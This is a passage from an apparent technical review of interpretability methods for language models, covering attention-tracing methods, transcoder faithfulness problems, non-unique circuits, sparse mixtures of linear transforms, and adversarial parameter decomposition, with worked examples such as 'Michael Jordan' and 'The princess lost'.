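| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A signal counts as interpretable if a language model can describe it and a judge model finds that the description fits the signal's strongest examples more often than random text. This is a fairly lenient standard, but most signals in Gemma still fail it. The removal test also measures a signal's effect on attention, not on the answer, so a signal can be necessary for a head to attend to a word even if the model would give the same answer without that head.

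Franco and colleagues also traced a prompt similar to the running example. Gemma completes "What sport Jordan played? A: Basketball. What sport Tom Brady played? A:" with "football". The trace identifies heads that attend to "Brady" from the last position and heads that move "football" there. But the label for what makes one important head attend to "Brady" is "completion of words or phrases", which would fit almost any prompt.

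Their trace of the Dallas prompt in the same model has a more serious gap. It contains no separate Texas step, although Hanna and colleagues had found and tested one there. In the trace, an MLP layer writes a signal at the last position that makes a head attend to "Dallas", and this head moves "Austin" to the end. The Texas step is probably missing because ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal. On the Jordan prompt, it could identify which MLP layers made "Jordan" attract attention, but not how they used "Michael" and "Jordan" to do so.

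### Same task, different circuits

Because ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model uses the same circuit for every prompt in a task. They wrote 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They measured how much the circuits overlapped in both their connections and the directions those connections used.

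In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups based on the order of the names. In Pythia 160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for two prompts with the same wording were barely more alike than those for any two prompts.

A head in GPT-2 that copies the right name to the output illustrates the difference. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", comes second. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, this mark would point to the wrong person, and the copying head relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure.

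The multilingual model mGPT gave a similar result for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. It used many of the same heads in all four languages, but some signals between the heads were specific to one language.

Some of the variation could come from the method, since a small change in an attention weight can move it across the threshold and change the circuit. But chance alone would not sort GPT-2's circuits so neatly by the order of the names. The result may also help explain why, as Miller and colleagues found, a circuit can match GPT-2 well on average but badly on individual prompts. A list of heads that works for a thousand athletes might be correct for the Jordan prompt and still not show what those heads respond to in that prompt.

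### Treating every layer as a lookup

ACC++ stops at MLP layers, while a method called UNPACK continues through them. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, observe that attention and MLP layers have the same form:

output = Σ φ(score(i)) × value(i).

In an attention head, i runs over the positions, φ is the softmax, and the value is what the head copies from each position. In an MLP layer, i runs over the neurons, φ is the activation function, and the value is the neuron's output direction.

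UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and passes this credit backwards. Within a layer, it first divides the credit among the positions or neurons according to what they contributed. It then divides each share among the earlier components that produced the scores, repeating this until all the credit reaches the words of the prompt. For attention, the full version follows the query, the key and the copied value, giving each a third of the credit. Like ACC++, it needs only one run of the original model.

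Chen and colleagues tested six versions on 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small. The best version gave the most credit to the right name on 97% of the prompts, while versions that followed only the keys did so on between 1% and 21%. A high score is partly trivial, because the model copies the right name from the prompt, so tracing credit back leads to that name.

They therefore looked at the credit for the wrong name, which appears twice. GPT-2 is known to use the second mention to detect the repetition and suppress that name. The first mention received 22.2% of the credit and the second only 7.3%, close to the 8.7% that an unrelated name received in a similar position. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models they tested, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups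 of heads in at least 95% of its traces.

These results are encouraging, but they all come from one well-studied task, and Chen and colleagues used the same task to choose the best version. The method also depends on a constant that limits the credit when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In a check on ten prompts, the gap in credit between the two mentions was stable when the constant was 0.6 or higher, but when it was zero, the second mention got more credit than the first.

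Chen and colleagues score how much one component influences later layers, and they checked these scores by removing components from the Pythia models. Within a layer, removing higher-scoring components generally did more damage, with average correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 for effects on MLP layers and 0.72 to 0.86 for effects on attention. This supports the individual scores, but not the long paths that UNPACK builds from them.

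Tracing credit through an MLP layer also doesn't explain what the layer computes. The neuron in the earlier example subtracts 1 so that it is active only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. Without the subtraction, either name alone would activate it. UNPACK ignores constants such as this −1, so for the prompt "Michael Jordan" it gives each name half of the neuron's credit with or without the subtraction. The result correctly shows that both names contributed, but not whether the neuron needed both.

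Deeper in the trace, MLP layers also get a lot of credit simply because so many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues can filter these layers out when they know which type of connection to look for, as they did for GPT-2's known circuit. Nobody knows which type to look for in the layers that turn "Michael Jordan" into "basketball".

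## Can a graph match the output and still describe the wrong mechanism?

The graph of the Jordan prompt has a layer 1 feature for the full name "Michael Jordan". The model itself may not have such a one-step detector. A transcoder is trained to match each layer's output with few active features, regardless of the steps the model takes to compute that output.

### A feature the network doesn't have

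Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a network simple enough to understand completely. The network replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i)).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles the positive case and the other the negative case. Each neuron takes only one number as input. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on p and outputs p.

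For example, such a feature could have activation ReLU(x(1) + x(2) + x(3) − 2) and write that amount to each of the first three outputs. On p the activation is 1 and the output is correct. An accurate account of the network would need three active features here, so using a single feature lowers the sparsity penalty without making the output on p less accurate. But if x(1) rises to 1.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1) and the feature outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

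Olah found that these features form when an input is repeated often and the sparsity penalty is strong. Both conditions probably hold for "Michael Jordan", a very common name in text. The layer 1 feature may still be correct, because language models also memorise common phrases, and a transcoder should have features for them.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare Jacobians. The Jacobian of a layer lists how much each output changes when one slightly increases each input. At p, for the first three numbers, the network and the invented feature give very different lists:

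| Input increased | Change in the network's outputs | Change in the feature's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would be very expensive, so the penalty compares their effect on a random direction v:

average over v of ‖J(layer) · v − J(transcoder) · v‖².

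In the toy model this removed the false feature, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and points out two difficulties. First, a transcoder could match the Jacobian without capturing the real mechanism, by learning features with large weights that are barely active. Such features change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the training loss. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which an explanation should leave out.

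Transcoders for real models match poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Almost all of this came from features that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. The other features together scored only about 0.05 and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

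This matters for the Jordan feature because transcoders detect two-word phrases and neurons mostly don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 such phrases and looked for the best feature and the best neuron for each. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron's in almost none. They are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases separately. Qwen's neurons for Barack Obama and other famous people suggest that some models do have detectors for individual names, so the Jordan feature could still be accurate.

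### Two steps that became one

Olah notes that the errors of an ordinary transcoder are limited because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its early features can write to the outputs of later layers without any later feature taking part.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to see what happens. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

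e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore 2 when both XORs are true, which makes i = 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and i is 0.

The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it used no features in the second layer and did everything with eight features in the first. Four of these each detected one of the four complete inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected cases in which one XOR was false. Per-layer transcoders were equally accurate, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron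 does.

The two accounts predict different results if someone stops e, f, g and h from reaching the second layer. The hand-built network can then never output "true". According to the CLT's graph, the intervention should make no difference, because the first-layer features produce the answer directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut through the term ‖Dec(i)‖, the combined length of all the directions that a feature writes. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write one such direction have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap because it caps the penalty on any single feature. Some CLTs instead allow a fixed number of active features, so a feature can write to more layers without any added penalty.

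The penalty counts only active features, so a lookup table with thousands of entries incurs little penalty if one entry is active at a time. The size of the transcoder is the main limit on the table. The toy network has 16 inputs, while a language model handles more combinations of words than anyone could list. A transcoder can still have entries for common combinations, and famous athletes are good candidates.

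### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. One would expect this if early features in the CLT do computation that later features would otherwise do.

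They also traced several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B and added up the direct positive edges into the most likely answer. Every layer contributed a similar amount with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the total came from features in the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is weaker because a feature that persists through the model counts towards the layer where it first appears, even if the CLT describes it correctly, and because different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders.

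Their most concrete example is the MIT licence, a standard text that permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" software. Gemma predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability, and the question is whether it only recites the text. The graph from per-layer transcoders combined features that promote any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling", with features that are active in lists of present-tense verbs and promote more of them. In the CLT's graph, a feature for saying "sell" connected mostly to features for particular tokens in the first two layers, which looks like pure memorisation.

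The researchers tested the verb features on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of these prompts, and were not active in any of 20 control prompts. Steering them to −0.7 times their normal strength, a mild setting for such experiments, changed "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same features pushed the model towards words like "publishing" and "printing". This is good evidence that Gemma has a general step for the form of the verb, and the researchers found no counterpart to it in the CLT. They acknowledge that the model could still be reciting the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added structure the model doesn't have.

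### Does a shortcut matter if its predictions are right?

One reader objected that the toy CLT is correct on every input, and that a single layer could compute the same function. On this view, an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The reader suggested feeding the toy network numbers other than 1 and −1, because the lookup table would probably fail on them.

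Lange and colleagues liked the test but disagreed with the definition. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and their outputs won't show which program uses which method. Lange and colleagues are right that the programs differ, although someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers can reasonably ignore the difference. It matters for an explanation of the Jordan prompt, which also has to predict what happens when someone changes part of the model.

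A second critic found the licence example unconvincing because the CLT may have missed a feature in just that one case. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic. The GPT-2 comparison supports their reply, but they have only one detailed case from a language model and no ground truth for it.

They propose penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to nine layers would carry a penalty of 9 instead of 3. They had not tested this, but someone who had tried a similar change on Qwen 3 reported little effect on how the active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next five layers or so, which would rule out the longest shortcuts.

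### When reasoning looks like recall

The Dallas prompt has the same structure as the hand-built network, with one step that finds Texas and another that finds its capital. A CLT could learn a Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the middle layers and "Austin" to the late ones. The graph would then have an edge from Dallas straight to Austin, and a reader would conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

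The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a shortcut edge like this and a Texas step. Swapping Texas for other places changed the answer as expected, so the CLT did not erase the intermediate step. No comparable test confirmed the shortcut. One could test it by blocking later layers from reading the information about Texas and measuring how much support for "Austin" remains, because that support cannot have come through the Texas step. Until someone does this, part of the shortcut may be an artefact of the CLT.

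If an intermediate step appears in a CLT's graph and is supported by interventions, it is probably real. But a step's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the training penalty favours leaving steps out.

On the Jordan prompt, the same bias could hide the lookup. If the model gradually turns the name into a sport over several MLP layers, a single CLT feature in layer 1 can write the result of each of those layers. An attention head then carries the sport to the final "of", and the graph has a direct edge from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". The graph still matches the model's output, but it omits the process that *Fact Finding* failed to explain, because the output directions of one feature encode the result of every step.

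### Changing a fact to see whether the graph notices

A graph is hard to check against a language model's true mechanism because nobody knows that mechanism. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, address this by changing part of the mechanism themselves. They use an existing editing method to alter the weights of MLP layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then build a new graph with the CLT from before the edit and compare it with the original.

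Features connected with Paris disappeared from the new graph, including one that is most active on "Grand Palais at Paris". Features for Italy, ancient Rome and the papacy appeared. Many of these new features were in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", within the range the researchers had edited.

But the CLT explained the edited model much less well. Across 20 edits, the median replacement score, which counts only paths made entirely of features, fell by about 0.3. Completeness fell by only about 0.06, so on that score alone the graph would have seemed almost as good as before. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the researchers had not edited. Friedman and Song conclude that error nodes took over the part of the computation that the CLT could no longer describe.

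Training the CLT further on the edited model did not help, but the attempt was weak. The training used general Wikipedia text and stopped once the CLT did as well on it as before the edit. One edit barely changes the model's behaviour on such text, so this happened at the first check, after 100 steps.

Finding the features that belong to the new fact also required filtering. Across 500 edits, new features made up 94.4% of the graph by the simplest count. Friedman and Song compared the changes with those on prompts about unedited facts and kept only the larger ones, which reduced the share to 14%. To test the selection, they took the top 5% of the new features from the unfiltered list and switched them on in the unedited model. Over 24 edits, this raised the logit of the new answer by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The selected features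 were no better at suppressing the old answer than those chosen by influence.

The experiment shows that a frozen CLT can detect a change in a known place. It is less informative about facts the model learned in training, which may take a quite different form from an association that an edit inserts into a few layers all at once.

### Adding by angles or by table

Two methods sometimes produce different explanations of the same ability, as with the helix and the lookup tables for addition. A helix combines a straight line with circles, and a circle is useful for last digits. If each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The last digit of 6 + 9 is 5, and the same rule works for all pairs of digits.

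In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the lookup tables in transcoder graphs to the training objective, which preserves the information in the model's activations but not their geometry. A table needs up to 100 entries just for the last digits.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, in which earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. The activations of these neurons repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. The transcoders had features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder can contain the periodic features, but you can't see them in the graph of a single sum, because a repeating pattern is only visible when the numbers change.

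GPT-2's "greater than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", is a similar case. A 2023 study led by Michael Hanna found neurons that suppress years before the first year and promote years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested CLT features on every possible first year and found a much messier set. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" mainly promoted years above 60, even when the war in the prompt began in 1790. Another feature promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

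Goodfire chose these features from one prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Choosing features from many prompts might have produced a tidier set. The earlier study also looked at neurons, which exist in the model however we interpret them. I would give its account more weight for how GPT-2 compares years in general, but the CLT may still describe some of what the model does on this prompt.

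### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A transcoder can replace one mechanism with another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests would pick out a single explanation even without a transcoder. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which was small enough for them to list every circuit in it.

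A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These use different intermediate steps, so a network that uses one should not appear to use the other. The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right output by themselves, then for logic gates that match the activity of the neurons. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could play the role of each intermediate step. A match counted only if the neurons responded correctly to every swap of activations, as in causal abstraction.

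| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce every output | 85 |
| Average number of valid interpretations per circuit | 536 |
| Combinations of circuit and interpretation | 45,543 |
| Placements of the two algorithms that pass every swap | 159 |

Both algorithms passed. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

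The largest counts come from a fairly weak test. A circuit just had to give the right output when run alone, so some of the 85 may differ only by a harmless extra connection. The 159 placements are more troubling because they passed the stricter test with swaps.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that picks the right name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. After 20 searches, all the circuits shared just 11 connections.

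However, these circuits only had to prefer the right name to the wrong one. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits found under this lenient goal shared about 6% of their combined connections. That figure rose to 34% when the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Requiring the right probability for "basketball" would therefore narrow the choice of circuits for the Jordan prompt, though not necessarily to one.

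The searches also switched off more than 95% of the model's connections by setting them to zero. The remaining connections may form a circuit that could do the task but that GPT-2 doesn't rely on when all its connections are active. Chen and colleagues believe that the different circuits are all active in normal use, but their experiments show only that each is sufficient.

### Do we need a unique explanation?

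Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that we don't need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Several explanations of a model could likewise coexist, provided that they help people predict and control it. This is sensible when the explanations predict the same result for every intervention. If their predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong, and a further experiment can show which.

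*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point with two redundant paths, like A and B in the earlier backup example. The circuits {A} and {B} reproduce the output equally well and are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help. Only interventions on the separate paths can narrow down the candidates.

Another reply is that circuits can look different and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for this, and if it is right, a low overlap in connections exaggerates the disagreement. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they could not replace each other. The number of alternatives also seems to depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models. Alternatives were common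 when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The model's 65% confidence in the Jordan completion is somewhere in between.

### Transforms instead of features

Better tests can reject a wrong mechanism, but it would be preferable not to build it into the graph. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose a different substitute for MLP layers, which they call a MOLT. Its output is

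f(x) = Σ φ(e(t) · x − b(t)) × U(t) · V(t) · x.

Like a transcoder feature, the first factor uses one direction in the input to determine how active transform t is. A transcoder feature would then write a fixed direction, whereas the transform multiplies the whole input by the matrix U(t) · V(t), so the direction it writes depends on the input. In principle, one transform could rotate the representation of a number by the required angle, where a transcoder would need many separate entries in a lookup table.

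The early results are good. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output better than transcoders that had the same number of active units and were trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. In the 18-layer model that completed the Jordan prompt, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer than the transcoders' to those of the original layers. Larger transcoders did worse on this measure than smaller ones, while MOLTs varied less with size. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports a similar advantage over transcoders for a closely related design.

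Comparing the number of active units makes the new method look better than it is, though, because one transform can write up to 512 independent directions, while a transcoder feature writes only one. That flexibility also makes it easier to match a Jacobian. A MOLT with a few active transforms may follow the original layer more closely and still leave more for a person to interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues report this difficulty themselves. Transforms don't represent concepts, so the researchers need sparse autoencoders to supply the features, and they label each edge between features with the transforms that carried it. Some of these labels made sense, but many edges ran through transforms that are active on words like "is" or "Assistant". In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which explains little about how the model gets from a country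 to its capital.

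## Does taking apart the weights give a sounder explanation?

Transcoders and MOLTs replace a layer with something simpler, which may not work the way the layer does. Parameter decomposition keeps the layer and divides the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents, so that researchers can test which of them the model needs on a given prompt.

The subcomponents in a division have to add up to the original weights, the model should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, a researcher could treat the whole network as one subcomponent.

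### Removing a piece of a matrix

In practice, "simple" mostly means that a subcomponent has rank one. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, u · vᵀ. It measures how far its input x points along v, then writes that amount in the direction u:

output = (v · x) × u.

Suppose a model represents basketball players by the vector (1, 1) and baseball players by (1, −1). Writing a matrix as its rows, separated by a semicolon, let

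W = [2, 1; 1, 2].

This is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

A = [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] and B = [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5].

| Input | Output of W | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Baseball player (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Removing B from W leaves W − B, which is A. The output for basketball players stays the same, and the output for baseball players disappears. Setting a single weight of W to zero would damage both outputs, because every weight contains part of A and part of B.

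W can also be split by column into [2, 0; 1, 0] and [0, 1; 0, 2]. These also have rank one, but both kinds of player need both, so the requirement that few subcomponents be necessary favours A and B. Removing a subcomponent tests whether the model relies on that read-and-write operation for a given input. It doesn't reveal what the read and write directions mean, so researchers still have to label them.

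### Random removals and two sporting facts

The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each of its pieces covered all the network's weights, so each took up as much memory as the whole model. The method used attributions to select the few pieces that mattered most for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from mid-2025, switched to rank-one subcomponents. It also trained a function to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, which is 0 if the model can do without it on a given input and 1 if it can't. Training removed random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents and penalised any change in the output.

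In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the stochastic version to factual recall. They used two sentences whose last word GPT-2 small predicts correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Together, the two sentences needed 96 subcomponents. Three of these, all in the first MLP layer, were each specific to one athlete. Two were active on parts of Bryant's name and one on "Woods".

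The researchers then removed the matching directions from GPT-2's own weights. The probability of the right sport fell sharply, with little effect on unrelated facts. For Bryant, they had to remove both directions to get the full effect, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. After the edit for golf, the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the link from the athlete to the sport.

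This suggests that GPT-2 links some names to a sport as early as the first MLP layer, before the layers where *Fact Finding* located most of the lookup in Pythia. But Christensen and Smith didn't trace how the information gets from there to the answer. The figure of 96 also makes the explanation look smaller than it is, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and attends equally to every position.

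A more serious problem is that two sentences use very little of the model, so training can write new computation into the unused parts, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that output "golf". Christensen and Smith made this harder by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that any added computation also had to work with the original layers. They did not search for removals that would expose added computation.

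### Choosing the worst removal

Removing subcomponents at random can fail to expose a bad decomposition. Suppose "basketball" leads "football" by 2 points, and a decomposition marks two subcomponents, C and D, as unimportant even though C adds 5 points to "football" and D subtracts 5.

| Kept | Effect on "football" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0 | "Basketball" leads by 2 |
| Neither | 0 | "Basketball" leads by 2 |
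| C only | +5 | "Football" leads by 3 |
| D only | −5 | "Basketball" leads by 7 |

A test that removes everything unimportant at once covers only the second row, and the decomposition passes. If a test instead keeps a random share of each unimportant part, C and D partly cancel out and "football" is the top answer only 18% of the time. Yet both C and D clearly affect the answer.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require the output to stay nearly the same no matter which unimportant subcomponents are removed, fully or partly. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, comes mainly from the company Goodfire and uses a second optimiser, the adversary, to search for the removals that damage the output most.

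If g is a subcomponent's causal importance at one token, the share of it that remains is

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays in full. With g = 0, m equals r, and the adversary can keep any share it likes. Each weight matrix then becomes the sum of m × u · vᵀ over its subcomponents.

The adversary starts with some value of r for every subcomponent. It calculates how a small change in each value would affect the difference between the altered and original outputs, then moves all the values in the direction that increases the difference. During training it makes three such updates on each batch of text, while the main optimiser adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the difference.

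Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | A change in the output when the adversary chooses r |
| Stochastic reconstruction | A change in the output when r is random |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

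The first two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the importance term, p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the necessary subcomponents. The remainder is also treated as a removable piece, so the adversary can expose any important computation left in it.

The frequency term exists because one rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important on n tokens, the term adds a penalty of n × log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent that is fully important on six tokens adds about 16.8. Two subcomponents that are fully important on three tokens each add 6 apiece, or 12 in total, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

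An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict. In a model with superposition, inactive features cause a little interference that mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove all the negative interference on one text and keep all the positive, even though the model makes no real use of those features. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore force the adversary to use the same r for every text in an evaluation batch, so it must find faults that recur.

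### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving its embedding and unembedding whole. They split the other 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token.

The model's loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents in place, almost the same as the original's 2.71, but 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model reached that higher loss after about 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

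The adversarial results are mixed. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave 67. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and want more robustness, but they can't say how much would be enough.

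The decomposition does avoid feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available subcomponents from half the standard number to four times it, the method kept using about 6,500 to 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above. The number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. Splitting doesn't help the decomposition because the narrow subcomponents would have to be removable in any combination, and keeping several at once would make the output too large.

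The subcomponents also gave a lower loss than ordinary transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders on the model's final output as well. But those transcoders did 3 to 20 times worse when they were trained on inputs that included the errors of earlier layers and tested on inputs that didn't, or the reverse. The decomposition held up in all the tests.

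But the decomposition was less consistent across runs than ordinary per-layer transcoders. When the researchers repeated it from different random starts, the closest matches between subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, or around 0.5 when the read and write directions were compared separately. Transcoder features reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist. If so, working with the original weights doesn't remove the problem of multiple explanations.

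The network that estimates how much each subcomponent matters has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, more than 500 million weights, which makes it far larger than the model it helps explain. But anyone can check its estimates by removing the subcomponents it marks as unimportant.

The same method works on attention layers, since they are also made of weight matrices. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this in all of them. Studying one head at a time would have made this single operation look like several. Pairs of query and key subcomponents split an attention score into a sum, much as QK attributions do, but they use parts of the weights instead of features.

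### How the model gets from "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues traced several prompts through these subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = (sensitivity of t to s) × a(s) × g(s),

where a(s) is how strongly s is active and g(s) is its importance. The sensitivity is a gradient that ignores routes through other subcomponents, so it measures only the direct effect.

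Hundreds of subcomponents matter for the model's predictions across the whole sentence. To find the ones that matter for predicting "her", the researchers estimated the importances again for that prediction alone, using both random and adversarial removals. This left 150 subcomponents. The two strongest routes to the answer are as follows.

The first route carries the fact that a princess is female:

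1. The token "princess" activates a subcomponent in the first MLP layer's input matrix.
2. This activates one in the same layer's output matrix. It responds to women's names and to text about women, but also to some scientific text.
3. The last attention layer reads this information at "princess" and moves it to "lost". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to attend to "princess" mainly because it is the previous word.
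4. A subcomponent in that attention layer's output matrix raises "her". Removing it from the original model changes the top prediction to "his".

The second route starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the verb and activate others in the third. One of the third-layer subcomponents is active when a pronoun such as "her" is about to follow, and it directly raises the answer's score.

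For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and the graph shares 95 subcomponents with the graph for "The princess lost". It keeps the route from the verb but no longer has the one for femaleness. The overlap makes sense, since the two prompts differ in only one word.

The graph records how much one subcomponent affected another on this prompt, but no one could run it as a program. The output still comes from the original network, including its neurons and attention patterns. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete for this reason. They also note that gradients can underestimate an effect when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

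### Six parts that seem to be enough

When the researchers selected subcomponents without random or adversarial removals, they needed only six, which lay almost exactly on the two main routes. Most methods for finding circuits similarly look for a small set of parts that preserves the answer.

| What happens to the unlisted subcomponents | Probability of "her", 150 listed | Probability of "her", 6 listed |
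|---|---|---|
| All removed | 100% | 89.5% |
| Random amounts removed | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| The adversary chooses | 44.3% | Below 0.05% |

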